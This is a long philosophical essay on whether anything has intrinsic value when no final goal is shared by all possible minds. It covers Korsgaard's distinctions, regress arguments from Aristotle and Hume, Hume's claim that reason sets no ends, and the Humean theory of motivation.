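# Intrinsic value when no goal is shared by all possible minds

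## What it means to value something for its own sake

Intrinsic value, in the broad sense most moral philosophers use, is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than because it leads to something else. Money, the usual contrasting example, is good for what it buys, and many of the things it buys are good only for what they lead to. Pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty are common candidates for intrinsic value. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about which things have it, and some doubt that anything does.

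One reason for that doubt is the variety of possible minds. A possible mind is any mind that could exist, human or not, even if nobody ever builds or meets it. People already differ in what they care about most, and a possible mind might differ from every human being. It might understand friendship perfectly well and have no interest in it. The argument is that if no goal would move every possible mind, then nothing is good in itself, and there are only things that some mind happens to want. Whether this follows depends on several distinctions that the argument leaves out.

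Philosophers call the value a thing has as an end its final value, and the value it has as a means its instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a run of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that their needs be satisfied. Why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. And what is good about pleasure? Someone who replies "It just is" treats pleasure as good for its own sake, and treats the help as good for the sake of the pleasure. (Whether every such chain has to stop somewhere is a further question.)

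### Valuing and being valuable

People use the phrase "for its own sake" either to describe a mind or to make a claim about worth. Someone who says that Ann values chess for its own sake is describing Ann, who would play even if chess brought her no money, friends or fame. Chess is then one of her final goals, the things a mind pursues for their own sake. (Some writers call these terminal goals.) To call chess valuable for its own sake is to claim that it deserves to be valued this way, and Ann's enthusiasm does not settle whether it does.

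People can value something for its own sake when it has no intrinsic value, and something can have value that nobody recognizes. The philosopher Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a miser who values money for its own sake although it has only instrumental value, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear the same way although it has no value at all. Her example of unrecognized value is penicillin, which had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew what it could do. Langton's paper opens with Maria von Herbert, a young reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791 after the end of a love affair and later reported that nothing attracted her any more. Her letters are evidence that she had stopped valuing friendship and the sciences, but not that these had lost whatever worth they had.

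Some theories do tie worth to attitudes. *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (Korsgaard, 1986) uses "subjectivism" for the family of views that identify good ends by reference to some psychological state, such as pleasure or desire. An "objectivist" holds that the goodness is in the object and that people ought to take an interest in it for that reason. A subjectivist can therefore say that Ann's love of chess makes chess good. But that is a substantive theory of value, and it needs an argument because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

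### Final and instrumental, intrinsic and extrinsic

"Intrinsic" also has a narrower sense, which writers confuse with the broader one. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996, first published in 1983) argues that philosophers have conflated two contrasts. One is between final goods, which are good as ends, and instrumental goods, which are good as means. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. On the traditional view these are the same contrast, since whatever is good as an end must be good because of what it is like in itself. Korsgaard argues that a thing can be good as an end and still owe its value to its relations with other things.

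Korsgaard's best-known example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Nobody would want such a pan if pans were useless for cooking, so its value depends on its usefulness, which is a relation to cooks and food. Yet people who love the pan choose it partly for its own sake, on the condition that it is useful. She makes the same point about mink coats, whose buyers would not swap them for plastic parkas that kept out the cold better.

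Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, discusses the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen served its purpose long ago, Kagan suggests that it may be reasonable to value it for its own sake, and that the world would be worse if someone destroyed it. An exact duplicate would have the same non-relational properties but none of this value, so if Kagan is right, the pen's final value depends on its history.

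Langton broadly accepts the two distinctions but finds gaps in them. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. Instrumental value, which a thing has because of its effects, is therefore only one kind of extrinsic value.

A more serious difficulty concerns the word "source". Korsgaard counted a thing's value as extrinsic if it came from people's interest in the thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, object that this fails to distinguish the features *for which* a thing is good from whatever *makes* those features count. They compare this to chess, where a move is legal because of the kind of move it is and how the pieces stand, but human convention makes those facts matter. Similarly, a listener's preference might give a melody value entirely because of how the melody sounds. The value would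 then rest on the melody's own properties, although it would not exist without the preference. So "intrinsic" in the narrow sense does not mean "independent of minds". Langton reaches the same result by a different argument, concluding that extrinsic value can be objective and that intrinsic value can be merely subjective.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that final value does rest on intrinsic properties, and that the pan and the pen seem to show otherwise only because people assign the value to the objects instead of to facts about them. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that only facts have final value. On this view, the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life is good for its own sake. That role is part of the fact, so the fact has its value intrinsically, and the pan's value derives from it.

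Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, they argue, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that the right fact can always be found. People who treasure a dress that belonged to Princess Diana may not think its existence makes the world better, but only that it would be wrong to destroy it.

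In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker attacks the examples more directly. Suppose the pen has final value. By Kagan's account, it has that value because it was once a useful instrument. But it was valuable as an instrument only because the thing it helped to bring about was good. So the pen's value derives from the value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. Tucker concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, a separate category.

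This argument is strong against anyone who defines final value as value that does not depend on the value of other things, but weaker against someone who means only that the thing itself, and not some further result, is the proper object of care. Tucker is more cautious in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, arguing that crediting both an object and the fact about it with value would count the same value twice, but granting that this worry may not be decisive. The argument from possible minds depends little on who is right. Both sides agree that something can be good as an end, and neither the pen nor the fact that it survives has to interest every mind to be good in that way.

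### Good, good for someone, good of its kind

The word "good" is ambiguous in a way that matters to the argument. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, separates three uses. A hammer is good *of its kind* if it has the virtues of a hammer. Regular exercise is good *for someone*. And some things seem to be just plain good, which philosophers call good *simpliciter*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives "It is good that you came" as an example of this last use, and "It is good for him to talk to her" and "That is a good knife" as examples of the other two.

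Something can be good of its kind, or good for someone, without being good simpliciter. Jack may be a good thief even if it is not good that he steals. Korsgaard observes that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to make a living as an assassin, but this gives nobody a reason to help him acquire them. The same distinction applies to things that are good as ends. Health may be good for John in its own right, and not merely for what it lets him do, yet if John is a villain, one can consistently deny that his being healthy is good simpliciter.

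Some philosophers deny that anything is good simpliciter, or simply good. Peter Geach pointed out that a yellow bird is a bird and is yellow, whereas a good singer is not someone who is a singer and, separately, good. He inferred that nothing is simply good, only good as a thing of some kind. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection to G. E. Moore, whose theory of ethics starts from unqualified goodness. Tucker (2017) replies in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* that Thomson's objection misses Moore's subject, which was one particular kind of goodness among several, even though there may well be no single property that good toasters, good tennis players and good deeds all share. Korsgaard keeps the idea that things can be simply good but holds, in her later work, that whatever is good must be good for someone.

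People who argue that nothing is good in itself because minds differ must mean good simpliciter, or good without qualification, since other kinds of goodness don't depend on every mind sharing a goal. John's health can be good for John even if some possible minds don't have it as a goal, and a hammer can be a good hammer even if it doesn't appeal to creatures without hands.

### The argument from possible minds

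With these terms in place, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No final goal is shared by all possible minds.
2. Whatever is good in itself would be a final goal of every mind that fully understood it.
3. So nothing is good in itself.

Premise (2) is the universality requirement. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane mentions similar reasoning as one route to nihilism: perhaps talk about value commits people to the idea that everyone would agree under ideal conditions, and they would not.

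To see that (3) follows, suppose that friendship is good in itself. By (2), every possible mind that fully understood friendship would pursue it for its own sake. By (1), some possible mind does not. These claims contradict each other only if that mind fully understands friendship, so (1) must mean that, for any goal, some possible mind fully understands it and still does not have it as a final goal. The premises then imply that friendship is not good in itself. The same reasoning applies to everything else, so anyone who rejects (3) must reject (1) or (2).

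If every possible mind did share some goal, premise (1) would be false and the argument would fail. But the shared goal would not have to be good in itself, because every mind might be making the same mistake. Premise (2) makes universal appeal necessary for being good in itself, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

A good deal also depends on which minds count. "All minds" has at least four readings:

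- All possible minds. This makes (1) easiest to believe, because a single imaginable exception is enough to remove a candidate. It also makes (2) hardest to believe, since goodness would have to move minds with nothing in common with ours.
- All minds that feel. Minds without pleasure or pain drop out, and the shared goals might then include having the one and avoiding the other.
- All minds that reason well. Here the meaning of "well" carries the weight. If reasoning well includes pursuing what is good, (2) becomes true by definition, and (1) can no longer be established just by describing a clever mind with odd goals.
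- All humans. Premise (1) becomes a claim about human nature, and a contestable one. Aristotle thought everyone agreed that pain is bad and to be avoided.

The conclusion follows only if (2) covers every mind that (1) covers, and it is easy to miss when it doesn't. A writer might support (1) by imagining an alien intelligence that cares only about counting grains of sand, and then support (2) with the thought that a real good ought to appeal to any sensible person. Both claims may be plausible, but together they don't prove the conclusion, because the sand-counter is not among the sensible people for whom (2) was made plausible.

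Three standard positions in metaethics, the study of what moral and evaluative claims mean and whether any are true, bear on the argument. Moral realism is the view that some moral or evaluative claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. Error theory, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie made famous, is the view that evaluative claims try to state objective facts but that there are no such facts. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging something good necessarily brings some motivation to pursue it; externalism denies this. A realist who thinks that some things are good in themselves must reject (1) or (2). An error theorist can accept (3) without relying on (1) or (2). Internalism gives (2) some support, but being somewhat motivated to pursue something is much weaker than having it as a final goal.

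### From "nothing is good in itself" to "nothing is worth caring about"

People who accept (3) often go one step further:

4. So nothing can sensibly be valued for its own sake.

Claim (4) does not follow from (3), because (3) is about worth, while (4) judges the attitude of valuing something for its own sake. The child with the teddy bear shows that a person can have this attitude toward a thing that isn't good in itself. The argument needs another premise, such as that it is sensible to value a thing for its own sake only if the thing is good in itself.

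That premise is disputed. Hazlett argues in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* that desire is a species of evaluation and can be irrational, so someone who thinks nothing matters seems to be irrational in caring about anything. This contradicts the influential view, descended from David Hume, that desires cannot be irrational. Even if Hazlett is right, the charge of irrationality applies to people who *believe* that nothing matters. It does not obviously apply to someone who has never heard of (3) or who disagrees with it.

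R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that the despair behind (4) came from a confusion about language. Kahane retells Hare's story of a young Swiss guest who read Camus and became convinced that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that it expresses concern, and that concern is always somebody's. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis passed. Derek Parfit, a realist, thought this was the wrong response. In his view, the guest was mistaken about the world, because some things, such as suffering, really do matter. Kahane adds that the guest may have been right, a possibility that neither Hare nor Parfit wanted. Even then, things would still matter *to* him, which is all that valuing something for its own sake requires.

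A stronger form of nihilism would make (4) true on only one reading. Kahane distinguishes the claim that nothing is good or bad from the claim that nobody has any reason to do, want or feel anything. The two are separable as long as some reasons do not come from value. If both are true, there is no reason to love one's friends for their own sake, but there is also no reason to stop. If "cannot sensibly" means "has no reason to", (4) is then true but implies no criticism of anyone. If it means "would be making a mistake", (4) still needs the missing premise.

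Kahane expects that people who sincerely came to believe that nothing matters would care less about things, because what they care about depends on their beliefs about value. This is a prediction about human psychology, and it could come true even if the belief that nothing matters is false.

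## Why reasons for wanting things come to an end

People usually want one thing for the sake of another, and the regress argument is meant to show that this cannot go on forever. The best-known example is in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to Hume's second *Enquiry*. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants his health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might also say that he needs his health to do his job, that he works for money, and that money gets him pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another.

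Aristotle had made the same point some two thousand years earlier in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of goals would go on forever, and desire would be "empty and vain".

A chain of this kind can go on without end, return to something already in it, or stop at something the person wants for its own sake. The argument works by ruling out the first two possibilities. (Hume also held that reason cannot choose our ends, but the regress does not depend on this.)

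If the chain of reasons stops, there are no further ends to name, but there may still be more to explain. A biologist can explain why people hate pain. Someone who hates pain might also say he hates it because of how it feels, which describes the pain rather than something else he gains by avoiding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about value. A pleasant experience may be good because it is pleasant, and not because something else is good.

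### Means and ends in decision theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has the same structure. It represents how much an agent wants each possible outcome by a number, the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the outcomes, of the outcome's probability given the act times its utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose that walking raises someone's chance of health from 0.5 to 0.8, and that health is worth 10 to this person and illness 0.

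- Walking: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8
- Not walking: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

Walking is therefore worth 3 as a means. If the two utilities are equal, whether both are 0 or both are 10, then both acts score the same and walking is worth nothing, although it protects health as well as before. The value of walking is 0.3 times the gap between the two utilities, so walking has value as a means only if the walker cares which outcome happens.

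But the walker doesn't have to give any outcome a positive value. If health is worth 0 and illness −10, walking is still worth 3. Hume's man is like this in his first answer, which ends with his hatred of pain. He wants health only to avoid pain, so his values should be assigned to pain and its absence, and health becomes one more means.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses the same formula in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. His example is giving penicillin to a sister with pneumonia, which raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it to her, but would still want her to live just as much. Changing the probabilities changes what the person wants as a means, but doesn't change the utilities.

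The formula assumes that chains of wanting stop, so it does not prove that they must. As Yudkowsky explains, outcomes in this simple model do not lead to further outcomes. If the sister recovers and a black hole then swallows the Earth, the model treats the sequence as one outcome with one utility. The formula does show that probabilities alone never give anyone a reason to prefer one act to another.

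### Endless chains and circles

A finite mind could have an endless chain of wants if a simple rule generated them. For example, someone might want any given sum of money only in order to get a larger one. Most people would say that this person wants to get richer for its own sake, which would end the chain. Without such an end, it is hard to see what the person is after. The philosopher Paul Taylor, whom Conee (1980) quotes in *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, described a world of "practical people" who know how to get things done but have no reason to get one thing done rather than another. Taylor thought such a world was possible, and it illustrates what Aristotle meant by empty desire.

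If *A* is sure to bring about *B*, *B* is sure to bring about *C*, and so on forever, and each matters only because of the next, then all of them must be worth the same amount. But nothing in the chain determines whether that amount is 10, 0 or some other number.

A person might also pursue *a* for the sake of *b*, *b* for the sake of *c*, and *c* for the sake of *a*. Such circles are harder to dismiss, because they have a finite number of ends but no stopping place. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, argues that Aristotle overlooked them. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, replies that Aristotle would have counted a circle as a kind of infinity, since it leaves action with nothing to aim at. Vranas had already answered a similar defense by noting that Aristotle says people pursue some things because of themselves and sees nothing wrong with this, even though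 it would count as a circle with one member.

A circle in which each thing is wanted only for the sake of the next explains the value of those things no better than an endless chain does. Suppose someone works only to get money and wants money only to be able to go on working. Working raises the chance of having money by 0.8, and having money raises the chance of more work by 0.5. Work is then worth 0.8 times as much as money, and money is worth 0.5 times as much as work. So work is worth 0.4 times its own worth, which is possible only if it is worth nothing. If work and money were each certain to lead to the other, any value would fit, as in the endless chain. The commentators Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that a person in such a circle could get everything they desired and still gain nothing they really wanted.

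Vranas points out that this objection does not apply to mixed circles, in which a person also wants at least one member for its own sake. Friendship may help keep someone healthy, and health may make it easier to see friends, while the person also wants both for their own sake. Ideals of a life whose parts support one another are probably of this kind. They are compatible with the regress argument as long as its conclusion is that people want something for its own sake, not that they want something *only* for its own sake. For example, a cellist can play both for its own sake and for the sake of the quartet.

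### Dewey's endless ends

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist John Dewey argues that an end is a consequence that someone foresees and uses to direct what they are doing now. He rejects the idea that action leads to a final stopping place. A sailor steers for a harbor, but reaching it begins another activity as much as it ends this one. Similarly, people were shooting before they had targets, and they set up targets to make shooting more interesting. Dewey wrote that ends are "literally endless" because new activities keep having new consequences.

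He thought that belief in fixed ends was left over from Aristotle's science, in which an acorn's growth is an effort to become an oak. He also thought it did harm, because people who treat one result as *the* end stop looking at the other results of their actions, as when a politician justifies any measure by the welfare of the country.

This is a good objection to ends that are permanent or that override everything else, but the regress argument requires neither. The sailor may want to see his family tonight for its own sake and want something different next month. Dewey's own account of where ends come from also starts with likes and dislikes. He says people discover the consequences of their actions by accident, like some of them, and then aim at those.

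The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains how Dewey thought people should improve on these first likings. A woman loves ice cream, but it gives her a stomach ache. She considers taking pills, decides they would be a bother, and switches to a lactose-free kind that tastes just as good. Her new judgment is about consequences, as all value judgments are according to Dewey. But she can choose by consequences only because she likes the taste and dislikes the ache and the bother. If she later revises those attitudes, she will again rely on how she likes the results.

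Dewey accepted that people enjoy things for themselves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he says that arithmetic, as much as poetry, ought at some time to be "a good to be appreciated on its own account". He thought that a pupil who never enjoys a subject this way will make poorer use of it as a means to other things.

### One end or many

Even if every chain of wants stops somewhere, they need not all stop in the same place. Green compares the mistake of thinking they must to inferring that, because every father has some child, there is some child whom every father has. Logicians call this a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "every" and "some".

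Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and others accused Aristotle of wrongly inferring a single end from the regress, since he goes straight from the regress to "the good and the chief good". Vranas and Green defend him by pointing out that his sentence begins with "if". If there is an end for the sake of which we want everything else, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then that end is the chief good. On this reading, Aristotle supposes that there is a single end rather than inferring it from the regress.

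Vranas shows that the two suppositions fit together. If people pursue everything else for the sake of an end *E*, then *E* is the only thing they could pursue for no further end. The proof is valid, but the regress supports only the second supposition. Someone who wants both music and justice for their own sakes, and neither for the sake of the other, has no such *E*.

Aristotle allows elsewhere that action may have more than one end, writing that "if there are more than one", these will be the goods achievable by action. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* compares his view to one or more branching trees of activities, each with a single highest good at the top. Hume's two chains seem to end in different goals, one in avoiding pain and the other in getting pleasure.

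The same mistake is possible across minds. "Every mind that pursues means has some final goal" does not imply "There is some final goal that every mind has." A human being's reasons may end with a friend's happiness, and those of the alien who counts grains of sand may end with the count. Both have final goals, and they need not share any. The regress is therefore no threat to the premise that no final goal is common to all possible minds. Equally, that premise gives no reason to think that any particular mind lacks final goals. (A mind that wanted nothing at all would have no chain to stop.)

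### From what people want to what is worth wanting

Hume argues that one thing cannot always be a reason why people *desire* another, and concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account". If "desirable" means worth desiring, this is a different claim from saying that people desire something on its own account. A miser wants money for its own sake, but that does not make money worth having for its own sake. The two claims are closer for Hume, who says in the same sentence that such a thing is desirable because it agrees immediately with human feeling. Anyone who thinks worth is independent of feeling needs another argument to get from what people desire to what is worth desiring.

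One option is to apply the regress to value directly. If helping people is good only because of what it leads to, and that is good only because of something else, then it seems that something must be good without borrowing its goodness. (Korsgaard has a different regress, which runs from the worth of people's ends to the worth of the people who choose them.)

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley rejected the argument from borrowed goodness and held that all value is extrinsic. He argued, for example, that we can tell health is valuable as a means by noticing that it does not get in the way of our pursuits and that without it we run into problems we are less able to solve. We can learn this without knowing that anything is good in itself. Conee replies that these observations show only that health helps people achieve what they pursue. To show that health leads to something good, Beardsley would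 also have to show that those pursuits are worthwhile.

Beardsley also argued that we could never know that a thing had intrinsic value, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a thing might have intrinsic value even if nobody could know it. That is correct, but it largely fails to address Beardsley's point about reasoning.

Conee reaches a more precise conclusion than either side. He agrees with Beardsley that something can be valuable as a means even when nothing is good in itself, because it may prevent something bad. The Dutch boy who plugged the dike did something valuable even if all it did was stop the flood. The walking example works the same way if health has a value of 0 and illness a value of −10.

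Conee argues that if a means leads to something positively worthwhile, and not just to less harm, then something must be good in itself. If nothing were, the total worth of all the worthwhile effects in the world would be zero at best. Whatever worth an effect has as a cause belongs to the things it causes, which are already in the total, so adding it again would be double counting. That leaves only the worth the effects have in themselves, which by assumption is never positive. No means could then get positive worth from its effects, however long the chain. Someone who believes in endless chains could reject this way of adding up worth, but would then have to explain why the links are worth anything.

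Even if Conee is right, he shows only that if some things are positively worthwhile as means, then something is good in itself. Someone who is sure that medicine and schools are worthwhile in this sense can conclude that something is good in itself. A nihilist, who denies that anything is good in itself, can instead conclude that medicine and schools are not worthwhile in this sense. The regress cannot settle which of them is right. Hume's man can go for his walk in either case, because he only needs to hate pain and believe that walking will help him avoid it.

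## Hume's argument that reason sets no final goals

The man in Hume's example, who exercises for his health, can give no reason for hating pain. Hume thought nobody could, because he held that reason neither gives people their final goals nor shows those goals to be mistaken. He sets out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he means any desire, aversion or emotion, including calm ones.

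Hume's opponents thought that people could discover what is right by reasoning, and that this discovery obliged them to do it. *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper, 1988) describes two of these opponents, Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke compared the fit between a right action and its circumstances to the proportions of geometry, and Wollaston thought that immoral actions contradict themselves. Hume's argument develops Francis Hutcheson's earlier objection that knowing how things are related moves people only if they have an end in view.

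### How the argument works

For Hume, reason is the ability to find out what is true or false. He says people use it in two ways. In demonstration, they work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. In probable reasoning, they learn from experience what causes what.

Demonstration affects action only by helping people judge causes and effects. A merchant adds up his account with someone to find out what sum will pay the debt, and without some such purpose the total would not move him to do anything. Knowledge of causes also does not move people to act by itself. Someone who already dreads toothache will start to avoid sugar when he learns that sugar causes it, but if he cared about neither sugar nor teeth, the connection would not affect what he did.

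Hume then argues that because reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and that contrary impulse could have moved the person if it had acted alone. Reason supplies no impulses, so it cannot oppose the passions. Hume therefore says that reason is, and ought only to be, the "slave of the passions".

According to Hume, when people seem to overrule their desires by thinking, as when they let an insult pass or save for old age, a calm passion has outweighed a violent one. Calm passions such as love of life, kindness to children and the general desire for good cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason.

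Critics object that Hume begs the question by allowing reason only two uses. His opponents would have added a third, working out what one ought to do. Radcliffe and McCarty think the point about impulses makes a better argument. But that argument still needs the premise that a judgment about what one ought to do cannot produce an impulse, and a rationalist will deny that premise.

### The scratched finger

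So far the argument concerns what moves people. A goal might be mistaken even if nobody could be reasoned out of it, so Hume needs a further step to show that reason cannot find fault with goals. A belief is true if it agrees with what it represents. But a passion, according to Hume, is an "original existence" and represents nothing. His being angry, he says, no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Since a passion represents nothing, it cannot be false, and so it cannot conflict with reason.

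Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable in two senses. It may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. Or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he says, the fault lies in the belief, and the passion ends when the person gives up that belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

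Hume's examples follow from this. He says he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, if he chose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or if he knowingly preferred a lesser good to a greater one.

Suppose a man presses a button that destroys the world to save his finger from a thorn. He is unreasonable if there is no thorn or if the button does not work. If he is right about both, he has made no mistake that reasoning could correct. In the terms of decision theory, only his probabilities can be wrong, not his utilities. Hume says that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the choice, which leaves room for people to condemn it in some other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took up Hume's view in discussing whether intelligence can go with any final goal.

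The weakest step is the claim that a passion represents nothing. Fear is always fear of something, and Piper points out that a knotted stomach and a racing heart are not enough to tell fear from grief. A passion is partly defined by what it is about. Millican, in *Hume*, notes that Hume dropped the argument when he rewrote this part of his philosophy, and suspects that this was no coincidence.

Piper thinks that reason still permits Hume's preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of his finger. If a desire must have an object, reason can demand that the object be possible. That rules out wanting to be fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand, if the two really are incompatible, but not wanting the world to end.

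This defense assumes that a desire represents only its object. If wanting something also involves representing it as good, as Hazlett's view of desire as a kind of evaluation suggests, then the man with the button ranks the end of the world as better than a scratch, and he may be wrong about that if there is a truth about what is good.

### Taste and what is desirable on its own account

Hume thought there was no such truth for reason alone to discover. In the appendix that contains the exercise example, he gives reason and taste different roles. People use reason to discover what is there, while taste has a "productive faculty" that adds something new by coloring things with human feeling. Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty is the circle's effect on minds with a certain structure.

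Hume treats moral judgment the same way. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, but Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. People who condemn Nero feel something that he had hardened himself against, rather than knowing of a relation that he overlooked. Nobody blames a sapling that outgrows and destroys its parent tree, though it stands in the same relation to that tree as Nero did to Agrippina.

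A rationalist can answer that Nero did miss a fact, namely that the killing was wrong. Hume would ask where this fact is and when it began to exist. The rationalist's answer works only if there are evaluative facts beyond the circumstances of the case, as many realists believe.

Hume was not a nihilist. Millican quotes him as calling people who deny the reality of moral distinctions "disingenuous disputants". Hume says virtue is an end, desirable on its own account, "without fee and reward". It therefore has final value, because of how human beings respond to it. Human nature makes people disapprove of treachery whether they want to or not. Hume holds that not even God could change the standard of reason, whereas the standard of taste comes from the constitution of animals, and God gave each kind of being its own nature.

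A creature with a different nature could therefore agree with human beings about every fact and still see nothing attractive in kindness. Hume would reject the universality requirement, so he could accept that no final goal is common to all possible minds and still hold that some things are desirable on their own account.

Virtue could be good *in itself*, in the sense of being desirable for what it is, even if its value comes from human feeling. Similarly, a melody can be valuable for how it sounds even if it owes that value to a listener's preference. Modern theories that tie value to the valuer are similar on this point. But if "good in itself" means good independently of anyone's feelings, then Hume agrees with those who say that nothing is good in itself.

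Hume did not need every human being to agree, either. He discusses a "sensible knave", who appears honest but cheats when it is safe. According to Millican, Hume admits that someone with no wish to see himself as virtuous might be impossible to persuade. The feelings Hume relies on are common among human beings, but some people may lack them.

### Whether Hume had an account of rational ends

Many readers have found it hard to accept Hume's claim that preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger is not contrary to reason, and some have looked for a more moderate reading of him. If reason cannot criticize ends, it cannot criticize a man for spending his evenings howling at the moon, as long as he chooses effective means. Piper agrees that this is hard to believe but argues that Hume was committed to it.

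The best evidence on the other side is Hume's account of a "steady and general" point of view. He knew that people feel more strongly about what is close to them. They choose a small pleasure now over a greater one later, and they admire a statesman who serves their own country more warmly than one who served another country long ago. So that they can talk to one another, they learn to correct for this and judge from a standpoint they can share. This correction looks like a rational test for ends, since people judging from that standpoint would reject some ends.

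Piper replies that people reach this standpoint by dealing with others and finding common interests, not by reasoning. A calm passion that habit has made steady then moves them. Hume himself says that the "reason" able to oppose a passion is only a general, calm determination of the passions. Piper also considers the argument that the passions must be rational because they follow regular causal laws. This does not follow, since litmus paper also changes color in acid by a regular law, without the color being rational.

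Piper seems to read the text correctly, but Radcliffe and McCarty report that most recent work on the subject still looks for some sense in which Hume did, or could, count reason as practical. Finding one matters less if an end can be bad without being irrational. Hume wanted to list the "monkish virtues", including fasting, silence and solitude, as vices because they are neither useful nor agreeable to anyone. He could therefore object to a monk who values solitude for its own sake, even if the monk has no false beliefs about it. Much of that objection comes from reasoning about consequences, but it would not persuade a creature that lacked human feelings.

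### The Humean theory of motivation

Philosophers now use Hume's name for the view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Two people may both believe there is ice cream in the fridge, but only the one who wants some gets up. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself held this view. Millican says Hume thought beliefs could motivate, since he considered the belief that pleasure or pain is coming a chief cause of action. Piper compares such a belief to discovering a cherry pie on a table. Someone who had not seen the pie would not walk over to it, but the person who does walk over is moved by a desire for pie.

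The best-known modern argument, from Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), relies on the idea of direction of fit. Philosophers often explain this idea with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's list because people who have them try to make the world fit.

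Smith turns this into a claim about what the two states do. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false. A desire that *p* tends to persist, and disposes the person to make *p* true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that persists when the person sees that the goal is unmet, and that disposes the person to meet it.
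3. A state of that kind is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Critics have found exceptions to Smith's definitions. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people still believe it is straight. A basketball fan may stop wanting the team to win as soon as it falls behind. These cases show that the definitions need repair, but not that beliefs can motivate people without a desire.

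A more direct challenge is that a single state, which philosophers call a "besire", might be both a belief and a desire. Perhaps believing that racism is wrong already includes wanting less of it. Smith answered that no state can have both directions of fit, since it would have to both give way to and resist the same evidence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a good reply, which is that the belief that racism is wrong and the desire that there be less racism have different contents. A single state could therefore give way to evidence that racism isn't wrong and persist despite evidence that racism has not decreased.

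Smith can still argue that besires explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires do not, so the simpler theory is better. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) argues that this appeal to simplicity has several problems. Direction of fit may therefore explain how beliefs differ from desires without showing that every mind must keep them separate.

### Desires that come from reasons

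Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, accepts that everyone who acts has a desire but denies that this supports the Humean theory. Philippa Foot, who adopted his argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but on Nagel's view this may be true just because the thought of tomorrow moves him. The desire need not be a separate cause that makes the thought move him.

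Nagel contrasts desires that come over people, such as thirst, with "motivated" desires, which people have for reasons. He thinks a person who recognizes the present as only one time among others has reason to provide for the future. Similarly, a person who recognizes that he is only one individual among many has reason to help the others, whatever he feels about them.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden illustrates the stakes with a rational mantis from Mars who likes eating human brains. If beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, the mantis could know that eating people is wrong and keep doing it without any fault in her reasoning. If Nagel is right, that knowledge alone could stop her, and she would be irrational if it did not.

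Pigden sides with Hume. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but his parents were still among the causes of his existence. In the same way, the description of an action can imply that the person had a certain desire, and that desire can still be one of the action's causes. At most, Nagel has refuted people who try to prove the Humean theory from the meaning of the word "desire".

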